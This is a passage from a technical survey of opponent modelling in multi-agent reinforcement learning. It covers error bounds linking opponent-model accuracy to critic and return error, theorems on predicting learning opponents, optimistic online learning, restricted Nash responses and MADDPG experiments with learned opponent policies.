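$$\gamma\,\Big|\sum_{a_2'}\big(\hat\pi_2(a_2')-\pi_2(a_2')\big)\,\bar Q_1(o_1',a_1',a_2')\Big|\;\le\;\gamma\,e\,\Delta.$$

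Here $\Delta$ is the critic's highest value over opponent actions minus its lowest. Turning the real probabilities into the model's means moving a total probability of $e$ from some actions to others. At worst, all of it moves between the opponent actions that are best and worst for agent 1, which changes the critic's average value by $e\Delta$.

With two possible actions, the error always equals this limit. In the earlier example, L is worth $+1$, R is worth $-1$, and the opponent plays L with probability 0.6. A model that gives L a probability of 0.5 has $e=0.1$, so the error is $0.95\times0.1\times2=0.19$. Predicting only the most probable action is the same as using a model with $e=1-p$, which gives the error of $\gamma(1-p)\Delta$ derived earlier.

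With more than two actions, the error in the target can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose two of the opponent's three moves have the same value for agent 1, and the model swaps their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Then $e=0.3$, but the target has no error. The model's accuracy also matters little when $\Delta$ is small, for example when the opponent is too far away to affect agent 1.

### How the error accumulates in the critic

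Because the critic learns from targets that contain its own estimates, an error in one target spreads to earlier ones. Suppose agent 1's policy stays fixed and the critic converges on the values that the wrong model implies. Let $E$ be the largest error in those values. Each target then has an error of at most $\gamma e\Delta$ from the wrong probabilities and at most $\gamma E$ from the critic's error at the next step. Therefore

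$$E\le\gamma e\Delta+\gamma E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E\le\frac{\gamma\,e\,\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $e$ and $\Delta$ are now the largest values in any situation. With a discount factor of 0.95, the critic's error can be 20 times the error in a single target.

Some games reach this limit. One is the matching game, if it continues indefinitely with agent 1 always going right and the opponent going right with probability 0.8. A match in the current round is then worth $1+0.95\times0.8/0.05=16.2$. If the model predicts a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.8, each target is off by only 0.0475, but the critic converges to 15.25, which is 0.95 too low.

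The opponent's action in this game affects only the current reward, so $\Delta=1$. In other games, a single action can determine all later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ can then be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)=20$. This raises the limit for $e=0.05$ to 19, close to the maximum possible return of 20.

This calculation is closely related to the simulation lemma, a standard result about evaluating a policy with an inaccurate model of the environment. The lemma applies here because an opponent with a fixed policy is part of agent 1's environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the lemma's bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the term for errors in the transition probabilities becomes $\gamma eV_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $V_{\max}$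 is the largest possible return. This is the critic bound with $V_{\max}$ in place of $\Delta$, so it allows for an opponent whose every action could decide the whole game.

### From critic error to return

Zhang and colleagues, whose agents train on simulated play, derived a limit on the difference between agent 1's real expected return, $\eta$, and its return in the simulation, $\hat\eta$:

$$|\eta-\hat\eta|\le2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_1+2\epsilon_2+e)}{1-\gamma}+2\epsilon_1+2\epsilon_2+e\right].$$

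Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value, and the other terms are total variation distances. The last column of the table gives the total weight of each distance inside the square brackets.

| Term | What it measures | Weight at $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon_m$ | Error of the dynamics model (the learned model of the environment), averaged over the situations in past play | 19 |
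| $\epsilon_1$ | Change in agent 1's policy since it collected the data, in the worst state | 40 |
| $\epsilon_2$ | Change in the opponent's policy since then, in the worst state | 40 |
| $e$ | Error of the opponent model, in the worst state | 20 |

Policy drift has twice the weight of the opponent model's error. The reason is that $\epsilon_m$ describes the dynamics model only on past play, so the proof has to go from the current policies to the old ones and back. If agent 1 knows the dynamics exactly, this detour is unnecessary and only the opponent model's error remains:

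$$|\eta-\hat\eta|\le\frac{2r_{\max}\,e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The returns in this bound are normalised. Zhang and colleagues define the return as a discounted sum, but their proof multiplies it by $1-\gamma$, which turns it into a weighted average of the rewards. Each normalised return therefore lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and any two differ by at most $2r_{\max}$. This makes the bound informative only if $e$ is below $1-\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.95, that means an error below 0.05 in the worst state.

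Pinsker's inequality converts this threshold into a KL divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another:

$$e\le\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

| Discount factor | $e$ must be below | A sufficient KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Below 0.02 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | Below 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | Below 0.0002 |

Agent 1 cannot calculate the KL divergence from its training loss alone, because the cross-entropy loss is the sum of the KL divergence and the entropy of the opponent's policy, which agent 1 doesn't know. A loss of 0.70 nats is nearly perfect if the opponent chooses between two actions with equal probability, since the entropy is then 0.693 nats. If the opponent always takes the same action, the entropy is zero, so the same loss means a KL divergence of 0.70 nats.

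An error of even 0.05 is hard to achieve when the opponent is learning. In the drift example, the best averaging window left a typical error of 0.05, even though the game had only one situation to learn about. With several opponents, the bound adds up the errors of the models used to predict them, so three equally accurate models would each need an error below about 0.017.

### A tighter bound and the loss from acting on the model

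The threshold of $1-\gamma$ comes partly from a loose proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual argument adds an error of $e$ at every step without limit. With $e=0.05$, the total after 40 steps is 2, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. They instead track how much the real and predicted state distributions overlap. At least a fraction $1-e$ of the overlap remains after each step, so after 40 steps the overlap is at least $0.95^{40}\approx0.13$ and the distance is at most 0.87.

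For an opponent model with error $e$, their result limits the error in the normalised return to the following fraction of the reward range:

$$\frac{e}{1-\gamma(1-e)}.$$

| $e$ | Usual bound, $e/(1-\gamma)$ | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.83 |

The bound can't be improved using $e$ alone, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In a game version of their construction, agent 1 earns 1 per step until its partner quits, and nothing from then on. The real partner never quits, so with the table's discount factor of 0.95 the partnership is worth 20. If the model gives a 5% chance of quitting at each step, agent 1 values the partnership at only $0.95/(1-0.95^2)\approx9.74$, about half its true value.

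Agent 1 also needs to know how much it will lose by acting on the model. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most twice the value error. The model can undervalue the policy that is best in reality by at most the value error, and it can overvalue the policy that is best according to the model by at most the same amount. Since the second policy's value in the model is at least as high as the first's, the real gap between them is at most the sum of these two errors.

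With $e=0.05$, twice the tight bound is 1.03, so there is again no guarantee. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% of the reward range would require $e$ to be about 0.0026 or less in every state.

### Limiting the length of simulated play

One way to reduce accumulated error is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, AORPO, agent 1 starts each simulation from a real recorded state and continues it for $k$ steps. The return bound becomes

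$$2r_{\max}\left[k\epsilon_m'+\gamma^{k+1}(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)+\frac{\gamma^{k+1}(\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2)}{1-\gamma}+(k+1)\,e\right],$$

where $\epsilon_m'$ is the dynamics model's error under the current policies. The opponent model contributes $2r_{\max}(k+1)e$, so $k+1$ replaces the factor of $1/(1-\gamma)=20$. For $k=10$ and $e=0.05$, this is 55% of the largest possible difference in returns.

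Longer simulations increase this term but reduce the effect of policy drift, because the old policies account for less of the play. Suppose the dynamics are exact, agent 1's policy has not changed, and the opponent's has drifted by 0.05. With $e=0.01$, the bound falls from 97% of the largest possible difference at $k=1$ to 52% at $k=32$, then rises. With $e=0.05$, it is never below about 105%, so no simulation length gives a guarantee.

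Agents with several opponents can treat each model differently. AORPO uses the model of opponent $j$, whose error is $e_j$, for the first

$$n_j=\left\lfloor k\,\frac{\min_i e_i}{e_j}\right\rfloor$$

steps of a simulation. With $k=10$ and errors of 0.05 and 0.20, it uses the first model for all 10 steps and the second for only 2. The opponent models' combined contribution falls from $11\times(0.05+0.20)=2.75$ to $11\times0.05+3\times0.20=1.15$, in units of $2r_{\max}$. This is a large reduction, but the bound still guarantees nothing.

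For the other eight steps, agent 1 sends the simulated state to the second opponent, which returns the action it would take. A decentralised agent can do this only if the opponent answers such queries. In their competitive tasks, Zhang and colleagues let agents query only their teammates and used models for the rival team throughout. The rule also has no effect with a single opponent, because that opponent's model is automatically the most accurate one and agent 1 uses it for all $k$ steps, however poor it is.

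The rule also measures error differently from the theorem. For discrete actions, AORPO draws an action from the model for each of the latest recorded situations and counts how often it differs from the opponent's recorded action. This gives the average error over recent play instead of the error in the worst state, and it counts the opponent's randomness as model error. If the opponent goes left 80% of the time and right otherwise, and the model predicts exactly those probabilities, the two actions still differ 32% of the time. AORPO may therefore stop using a model of an unpredictable opponent early, even if the model is perfect.

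Zhang and colleagues also considered the reverse order, in which agent 1 asks the real opponents first and switches to models later. In their analysis, this order accumulates less error, but in their experiments agents learned faster with the original order. They suggest that real responses are more useful late in a simulation, when the models have become unreliable.

They also prove that the Q-values converge, but one condition is that the opponent models converge to the opponents' real policies. The theorem therefore does not indicate how much error the method could tolerate.

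### Errors across imagined levels

MBOM, the method of Yu and colleagues, has a further source of error because it builds each opponent model from the previous one. Let $\delta_0$ be the error in agent 1's value estimate when it uses the level-0 model, and let $\delta_m$ be the difference between the estimates from levels $m$ and $m-1$. The error at level $m$ is then at most $\delta_0+\dots+\delta_m$. If agent 1 gives level $i$ a weight of $\alpha_i$, the total error satisfies

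$$\varepsilon\le\alpha_0\delta_0+\alpha_1(\delta_0+\delta_1)+\dots+\alpha_{M-1}(\delta_0+\dots+\delta_{M-1}),$$

where $M$ is the number of models. Each difference counts in proportion to the weight on that level and all higher ones. The full theorem also limits every $\delta_m$ by a multiple of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the horizon matters here as well.

The bound rises even when an added level is more accurate than the ones below it. Suppose the correct value is 10 and three levels give estimates of 8, 9 and 10. Then $\delta_0=2$ and $\delta_1=\delta_2=1$. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the bound is $2+0.5+0.2=2.7$. The weighted estimate is 8.7, so the actual error is 1.3. Putting all the weight on the top level would remove the error but raise the bound to 4.

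The proof treats the combined model's value as the weighted average of the levels' values. This is exact for a single decision, but generally not for a game in which the opponent acts many times.

Yu and colleagues weigh this bound against the benefit of having more levels to choose from. They assume that the opponent's policy is one of the levels and prove that, with enough observations, the Bayesian weights approach the true probabilities of the levels. Weights equal to those probabilities do not always minimise the expected distance from the real policy, although Yu and colleagues state that they do for any measure of distance. Total variation is a counterexample. Suppose the opponent goes left with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and agent 1 considers the first 60% likely. The weighted prediction is 0.44, which has an expected error of 0.288, while predicting 0.2 has an expected error of 0.24.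 The weighted prediction is still the right one for a one-step target because it gives the correct value on average.

The theorems do not determine how many levels to use. In their experiments, two, three and four models performed similarly.

### A bound on the distance from equilibrium

Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Variational Stochastic Games*, connect the opponent model's error to the outcome for all players. Their agents receive a bonus for random behaviour, measured by the entropy of their policies. If the KL divergence from the model to the real policy is below $\epsilon_\rho$ in every state and rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, the error in the Q-values is at most

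$$\delta=\frac{2(1+\log|\mathcal A_i|)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\tfrac12\epsilon_\rho}+\frac{\epsilon_\rho}{1-\gamma},$$

where $|\mathcal A_i|$ is the number of actions available to the agent. The proof combines Pinsker's inequality with the kind of recursion used above. Because of the square root, halving the first term requires a KL divergence four times smaller.

With five actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, the error bound is about 104. This is larger than the whole range of possible values, which is at most about 72 with the rewards and the entropy bonus combined. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that range would require a KL divergence of roughly 0.00002 nats.

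The direction of the KL divergence also matters. If the model gives a probability of 1% to an action the opponent never takes, the KL divergence from the model to the real policy is infinite, though the total variation distance may be only 0.01. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when the opponent is deterministic and the model gives every action some probability.

Zhao and Zhang then study Markov potential games, in which a single function captures how each player's return changes when that player changes its policy. Games with a shared reward are one example. They prove that their algorithm reaches a joint policy from which no player can gain more than

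$$\delta+\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its own policy alone. The second term comes from the entropy bonus and remains even if the opponent models are perfect. With five actions it is at least 32, so this guarantee would be weak for any opponent model.

### The accuracy that matters for a decision

All these bounds use the error in the worst state and assume that every mistake has the worst possible effect. The derivation of the simulation lemma in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) starts from an exact expression. For an opponent model, the equivalent is

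$$V(s_0)-\hat V(s_0)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{a_2}\big(\pi_2(a_2\mid s_t)-\hat\pi_2(a_2\mid s_t)\big)\hat Q_1(s_t,a_2)\Big].$$

The expectation is over real play, and $\hat Q_1(s_t,a_2)$ is the value under the model, averaged over agent 1's own action. An error in a rare situation therefore contributes little, and positive and negative errors can cancel.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model is perfect except in one situation, which accounts for 1% of steps. In that situation its error is 0.5 and the spread of values is 1, so the error in the return is at most $20\times0.01\times0.5\times1=0.1$. By comparison, the tight worst-case bound for $e=0.5$ is 19.

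A wrong value may not change what agent 1 does, as in the one-round matching game. In the repeated version, the wrong model lowers every value in the critic by 0.95, so agent 1's choice stays the same.

A single decision between two actions shows when a prediction changes the choice. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the opponent plays L and 0 if it plays R. Action B earns 0 against L and 3 against R. If the opponent plays L with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p$ for A and $3(1-p)$ for B, so A is better when $p$ is above 0.75.

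| Real probability of L | Model's probability | $e$ | Agent 1 chooses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | A | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 | B | 0.20 |
| 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.02 | B | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.24 | B | 0 |

Agent 1 loses nothing by using the model with an error of 0.24, but loses 0.20 by using the one with an error of 0.06. It chooses the wrong action only when the predicted probability and the real probability $p$ are on opposite sides of 0.75, and it then loses $4\,|p-0.75|$. A small error can cause the wrong choice only if $p$ is close to 0.75, where the two actions are worth nearly the same, so the loss from an error of $e$ is always less than $4e$.

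This protection weakens when the effects of an error build up over many steps. In the earlier example of the partner who never quits, suppose agent 1 can leave the partnership for a safe income worth 12 in total. If its model predicts a 5% chance that the partner quits at each step, agent 1 values the partnership at 9.74, so it leaves and loses 8. If the safe income were worth only 5, agent 1 would stay despite the same error and lose nothing.

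The accuracy agent 1 needs also depends on how it uses the prediction. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) compared two planning algorithms in a simplified strategy game. Monte Carlo tree search usually benefited even from a fairly inaccurate opponent model. A planner that evolves sequences of actions quickly lost the benefit as accuracy fell, and sometimes did better by assuming that the opponent would never act.

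*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that, if the bounds cannot be made much tighter, one alternative is to train models differently. Cross-entropy trains an opponent model to match the opponent's probabilities everywhere, whether or not the opponent's action matters to agent 1. Agent 1 could instead give more weight to situations in which the critic's values vary widely across opponent actions. But the critic is unreliable early in training, so agent 1 might give too little weight to situations that later turn out to be important.

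## Theorems on whether a learning opponent can be predicted

The error bounds take the accuracy of agent 1's opponent model as given. Game theorists have studied whether a player can accurately predict an opponent that is also learning. They mostly use a simpler setting, in which two players repeat a one-state game forever and see each other's actions.

In this setting, an opponent's learning algorithm is a policy with memory, because it determines how the opponent will play after every possible history. Predicting the opponent means working out which of these policies it follows.

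No method can accurately predict the next action of every opponent. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, gives a short proof. Suppose a rule uses the history of play to predict the probability that the opponent goes left. If the opponent goes left whenever this probability is at most 0.5, and right otherwise, the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 in every round.

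An opponent can exploit a predictor in the same way. In matching pennies, the competitive version of the matching game, the opponent wins when the actions differ. If agent 1 uses fictitious play, an opponent that knows this can count its own past actions and choose the less frequent one. Agent 1 then earns nothing in any round, even though its estimate approaches the opponent's true overall frequency of 50–50. Agent 1 would earn 0.5 per round on average against any opponent by flipping a coin.

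### Beliefs that include the truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the best-known positive result in 1993. Each player in their model starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible policies. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule and always plays a best response to it. The theorem requires each player's belief to give positive probability to every set of possible courses of play that has positive probability under the players' real policies. According to the survey article *Belief Learning*, it is enough for each player to give the opponent's real policy some positive probability, however small. Kalai and Lehrer called this a "grain of truth". When the theorem's requirement is met, the players' forecasts become accurate, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

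A small probability is enough because it still limits the total forecast error. If agent 1 gives the real policy a weight of $w$, its belief assigns every sequence of opponent actions at least $w$ times the real probability. The expected KL divergence of its forecasts, summed over all rounds, is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$, which is 4.6 nats for $w=0.01$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the return bound required a divergence below 0.005 nats. The expected divergence can be that high in at most 921 rounds, however long the game lasts. Reducing $w$ to one in a million only raises this limit to 2,763 rounds.

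This calculation does not assume that the opponent is rational, so it also applies to an opponent that learns by gradient steps, provided that agent 1's belief includes the opponent's whole learning process. One way to try to form such a belief is to train on earlier learning trajectories, as LeMOL does.

Some experiments satisfy the condition by design. In *Learning to Play Against Any Mixture of Opponents*, Smith, Anthony and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a soccer game in which the opponent follows one of five frozen policies. Their method learns a Q-function for each policy and weights each Q-function by the probability that the opponent is using the corresponding policy. The opponent's real policy is therefore always one that the method considers. An opponent that kept learning could soon follow a policy outside the five.

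Kalai and Lehrer's result covers only the situations that the players reach. Suppose agent 1 wrongly believes that its opponent will permanently stop cooperating if agent 1 changes its behaviour. Agent 1 then never changes its behaviour, so it never discovers the mistake. *Belief Learning* notes that such errors can last forever. They matter because a policy update needs the value of actions that agent 1 rarely takes, and that value depends on how the opponent would react later.

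### When broad beliefs conflict with best responses

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee when both players respond to their predictions. Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other is following one of three policies, each with positive probability: always left, always right, or a coin flip in every round. If one player did follow one of these policies, the other would learn to predict it.

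But none of the three is a best response to this belief, because a best response has to depend on what the opponent does. From the second round onwards, agent 1 can respond optimally by copying the opponent's first action, and the opponent can respond optimally by choosing the opposite of agent 1's first action.

Suppose agent 1 starts with left and the opponent starts with right. In every later round, agent 1 goes right to copy the opponent, and the opponent goes right to avoid matching left. Agent 1 therefore wins all of these rounds. The opponent has now seen agent 1 choose both actions, so the coin flip is the only one of the three policies that remains possible. The opponent then predicts 50–50 forever, although agent 1 keeps going right. If both players had started with left, agent 1 would make this mistake instead.

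Nachbar's theorem covers much larger sets of policies. Each player has a set of "conventional" policies, such as all those that remember at most the last $k$ rounds, or all those that a finite computer program can carry out. The theorem requires these sets to be "neutral", which involves five conditions:

- The sets do not depend on the payoffs.
- They treat the players and the actions symmetrically.
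- They include simple variants of each policy, such as one that swaps left and right.
- They do not shrink when a player has more actions to choose from.
- For any policy that randomises, they include a non-random policy that uses only actions the original might take.

The game must also have no weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every other action whatever the opponent does. Then at least one player cannot have a belief that lets it both learn to predict every conventional policy and find a best response among its own conventional policies. The theorem generally requires sufficiently impatient players, but in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors it holds for any discount factor below 1.

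The proof is simple for matching pennies. For any non-random conventional policy that agent 1 might follow, the opponent has a conventional policy that always plays the opposite action. If agent 1 could learn to predict that policy, it would foresee losing every round and would do better by flipping a coin, so its original policy is not a best response. Randomising does not avoid this problem, because if a random policy is a best response, so is every non-random policy that takes only actions the random policy might take.

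For example, if each player believes that the other remembers at most $k$ rounds, a best response needs a memory of more than $k$ rounds. The abstract of the published version (1997) describes the outcome as each player choosing a policy that its opponent was certain it would not play.

Nachbar (2003) later generalised the theorem in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. *Belief Learning* notes that the conflict remains even if players only come very close to a best response. It adds that if players form beliefs without taking each other's payoffs into account, there will be some games in which they cannot both play best responses and learn to predict each other. This result is especially relevant to decentralised agents.

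Nachbar's theorem shows only that nobody can rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that the theorem's requirements are too strong, because players need to be able to predict only optimal play, not every conventional policy. Norman shows that this is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games, in which the players benefit from making compatible choices. One coordination game is the cooperative version of the matching game, where an accurate prediction gives the opponent no reason to change its behaviour.

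### Slightly uncertain payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, assume that each player is slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs, and place no restrictions on the players' beliefs. In their version of matching pennies, the players win a different prize for each outcome, such as an ice cream or a milkshake, and neither knows exactly how much the other values each prize.

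Suppose the opponent has been alternating, so agent 1 predicts that it will go left next. Agent 1 will then certainly go left. An opponent that is also good at predicting will foresee this and go right, which makes agent 1's prediction wrong. The same happens whenever a prediction leads either player to choose an action with certainty. Both players can therefore predict well only if at least one of them randomises.

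But a rational player randomises only if its actions have exactly equal expected value. Suppose the opponent earns 1 for a mismatch when it goes left and 1.03 when it goes right. Its actions then have equal expected value only if it predicts that agent 1 will go left with probability $1/2.03\approx0.4926$. It strictly prefers left if it predicts 0.49 and right if it predicts 0.50. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, so the opponent could make only finitely many predictions. Its bonus (0.03 here) could have been any number in a range, so the chance that one of those predictions makes its actions exactly equal in value is zero.

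This version of the argument, which Foster and Young credit to J. S. Jordan, applies to players who care only about the current round. Patient players might follow predictable patterns without randomising, so Foster and Young needed a longer proof to cover them. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The underlying game is a finite two-player, zero-sum game in which every Nash equilibrium gives every action a positive probability.
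- Before play begins, each payoff changes once by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The players know this distribution but see only their own payoffs.
- Both players are perfectly rational, have discount factors below 1, and learn only from the actions they observe.

If the random changes are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs, at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the mean squared error of its forecasts falls to zero over time, which still allows occasional bad forecasts. Players forecast the opponent's action probabilities, so they do not have to guess which action an opponent will pick at random.

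Foster and Young extended the result to every finite game when the changes are normally distributed, but the extension guarantees only a positive probability that some player never learns to predict.

The proof relies on a continuous range of payoffs. If agent 1 knew that the opponent had one of ten possible reward functions, the random changes would no longer rule out the opponent's actions being exactly equal in value. *Belief Learning* explains that when the real payoffs have positive probability, a player that learns to predict play eventually forecasts as well as if it knew the opponent's payoffs.

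### Opponents that learn by gradient steps

Foster and Young's players can change their policies completely from one round to the next, which a gradient learner usually cannot do. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies goes left with probability 0.8, and agent 1 responds by always going left. A rational opponent that foresaw this would switch to right immediately. An opponent that follows its gradient with a step size of 0.01 would move to 0.79 after one round and take 30 rounds to reach 0.5. Agent 1 would win 65.5% of those rounds on average.

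A gradient learner with a softmax policy randomises even when one action is better than the other, so Foster and Young's argument about exact equality does not apply. *Belief Learning* reports that a version of fictitious play in which players only approximately optimise converges to approximate equilibrium play in every zero-sum game. In matching pennies, a prediction of about 50–50 would then be correct for each round.

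Agent 1 still has to estimate the opponent's probabilities from the opponent's actions. If these probabilities change by 0.01 per round and agent 1 sees one action per round, even the best averaging window leaves a typical error of about 0.15. This error is statistical, and more observations per update or a good forecast of the opponent's next gradient step could reduce it.

However, gradient learning can also change behaviour suddenly. If a DQN opponent always chooses the action with the highest Q-value, and its values are 0.51 for left and 0.50 for right, lowering the value for left by 0.02 changes its probability of choosing left from 1 to 0. An opponent that models agent 1 and responds to agent 1's next action can also switch suddenly, which brings back the problem that Foster and Young describe.

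These theorems suggest that opponents will be hard to predict when their interests conflict with agent 1's and they respond quickly and sharply to what agent 1 does. The theorems do not give an expected error for neural networks that learn in games with many states and partial observation.

### Learning rules that limit the cost of bad predictions

Agent 1 can use predictions without fully committing to them. Optimistic online learning does this by treating each prediction as one extra round of experience. In *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2012), the learner knows the loss that each of its actions would have produced in past rounds. Let $x_t(i)$ be the loss from action $i$ in round $t$, and let $M_t(i)$ be the learner's prediction of that loss. One version of the method chooses action $i$ with probability

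$$f_t(i)\propto\exp\Big(-\eta\Big[\sum_{s<t}x_s(i)+M_t(i)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

For example, suppose agent 1 loses 1 for each mismatch, and the opponent has gone left in six of ten rounds. Agent 1 would have lost 4 in total by always going left and 6 by always going right. With $\eta=0.5$ and no prediction, it goes left with probability 0.73. If its opponent model now gives left a probability of 0.1, the predicted losses for the next round are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, and agent 1 goes left with probability 0.65. A best response to the prediction would always go right.

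Researchers judge these methods by their regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best single action in hindsight. With $d$ actions, Rakhlin and Sridharan's bound after $T$ rounds is

$$\operatorname{Reg}_T\le\frac{\ln d}{\eta}+\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\big|x_t(i)-M_t(i)\big|^2.$$

If $x_t$ gives the expected losses against the opponent's real probabilities, the maximum in the matching game equals the total variation distance $e_t$ between those probabilities and the model's. With the best learning rate, the bound becomes $\sqrt{2\ln2\sum_t e_t^2}$. The table shows the bound's value for 1,000 rounds.

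| Model error in every round | Limit on total regret |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | 7.4 |
| 0.50 | 18.6 |
| 1.00 | 37.2 |

In the last row, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong action in every round. An agent that played a best response to those predictions would lose all 1,000 rounds, whereas the better fixed action would lose at most 500. The agent's regret would therefore be at least 500, compared with at most 37.2 for the optimistic learner.

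This protection depends on the learning rate. The best rate for an error of 0.05 is about 0.74, but at that rate the bound would rise to 373 if every prediction were completely wrong. Agent 1 does not know the errors in advance, so it has to lower the rate as they accumulate. Rakhlin and Sridharan show that a standard way of doing this makes the bound only slightly worse. In the worst case, the bound is at most twice the usual bound for a learner that makes no predictions.

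If agent 1 sees only the opponent's actions, the opponent's randomness also counts as prediction error. Against an opponent that goes left 80% of the time, a perfect model has an expected squared error of 0.16 per round. The bound over 1,000 rounds is then about 15, even though the model is exactly right.

Agent 1 can also have low regret without making full use of its predictions. If the opponent alternates between left and right, any fixed action matches it half the time. Given perfect predictions, the optimistic learner with a very high learning rate matches 75% of the time, while an agent that acts directly on the predictions matches every time.

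Rakhlin and Sridharan suggest very simple predictions, such as the previous round's losses, an average of past losses, or the losses from the same phase of an earlier cycle. The first suits an opponent that changes slowly. In *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013), they point out that common learning algorithms with a small step size change their policies only slightly between rounds, which keeps the learner's regret low. Suppose the opponent's probability of playing left changes by at most 0.01 per round, and agent 1 learns that probability after each round. If agent 1 first predicts 50–50 and then always predicts the previous value, its regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 0.7.

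Two players can therefore benefit from predicting each other even in a zero-sum game. If both use Rakhlin and Sridharan's method for $T$ rounds, the distance between their average policies and equilibrium shrinks as $1/T$, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for standard methods.

*Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games* (Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to games with more players. If every player uses a suitable learning rule that gives extra weight to recent rounds, each player's average regret over $T$ rounds falls in proportion to $T^{-3/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, average regret after 10,000 rounds is 0.001 instead of 0.01. An adjusted version keeps the faster rate when the other players use suitable rules, and achieves roughly the slower rate against an adversary. *Learning in Games* (2016) shows that a broader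 class of learning rules also leads quickly to outcomes with high total welfare.

### Restricted Nash responses

If agent 1 knows the rules and payoffs of a zero-sum game, it can decide in advance how much to rely on its opponent model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced restricted Nash responses for this purpose. Agent 1 solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability $\rho$ and can otherwise play however it likes. Agent 1 does not know which of these is happening, so it chooses the policy that maximises

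$$\rho\,V_1(\pi_1,\hat\pi_2)+(1-\rho)\min_{\pi_2}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

where $V_1$ is its expected return. With $\rho=1$, it plays a best response to the model. With $\rho=0$, it plays its part in a Nash equilibrium.

One example is rock-paper-scissors with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. The model predicts that the opponent will play rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time.

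| $\rho$ | Agent 1's policy | Average reward if the model is right | Average reward in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | Each action one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 0.89 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.89 | Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The middle policy gives agent 1 two thirds of the available gain with one third of the maximum risk. Two-action games may offer no such compromise. In matching pennies, if the model predicts that the opponent goes left 60% of the time, agent 1 switches directly from flipping a coin to always going left when $\rho$ passes 0.83.

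Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player Texas Hold'em poker. The resulting policies were much more robust than best responses and still exploited the tendencies the model predicted. The researchers also used an algorithm that learns during play which of several prepared policies to use. It performed far better when those policies were restricted Nash responses than when they were best responses.

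Agent 1 still has to choose $\rho$, and a single value may not suit the whole game. It could use a higher value in situations where it has often seen the opponent act, and a lower one where it has little data. Against a learning opponent, it would also need to reduce $\rho$ as its observations became outdated, and solve the modified game again after each change.

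## Experiments that replace the opponent's real policy with a learned model

Agents have learned successfully with opponent models that are probably much less accurate than the error bounds require. Researchers have tested this by comparing agents trained with a learned model to agents trained with access to the opponent's real policy. Most of these tests use small cooperative tasks, and the agents with learned models often still have some other access to their opponents.

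### MADDPG with learned policies

In 2017, Lowe and colleagues tested a version of MADDPG in which each agent replaces the other's real policy with an approximation that it updates during training. They used the task in which a speaker directs a listener to a coloured landmark. The entropy weight $\lambda$ was 0.001, and the other settings matched their main experiments. The speaker's model of the listener was poor, with a "fairly large" KL divergence from the real policy, but agents with learned models had the same success rate as agents that used each other's real policies and learned almost as quickly.

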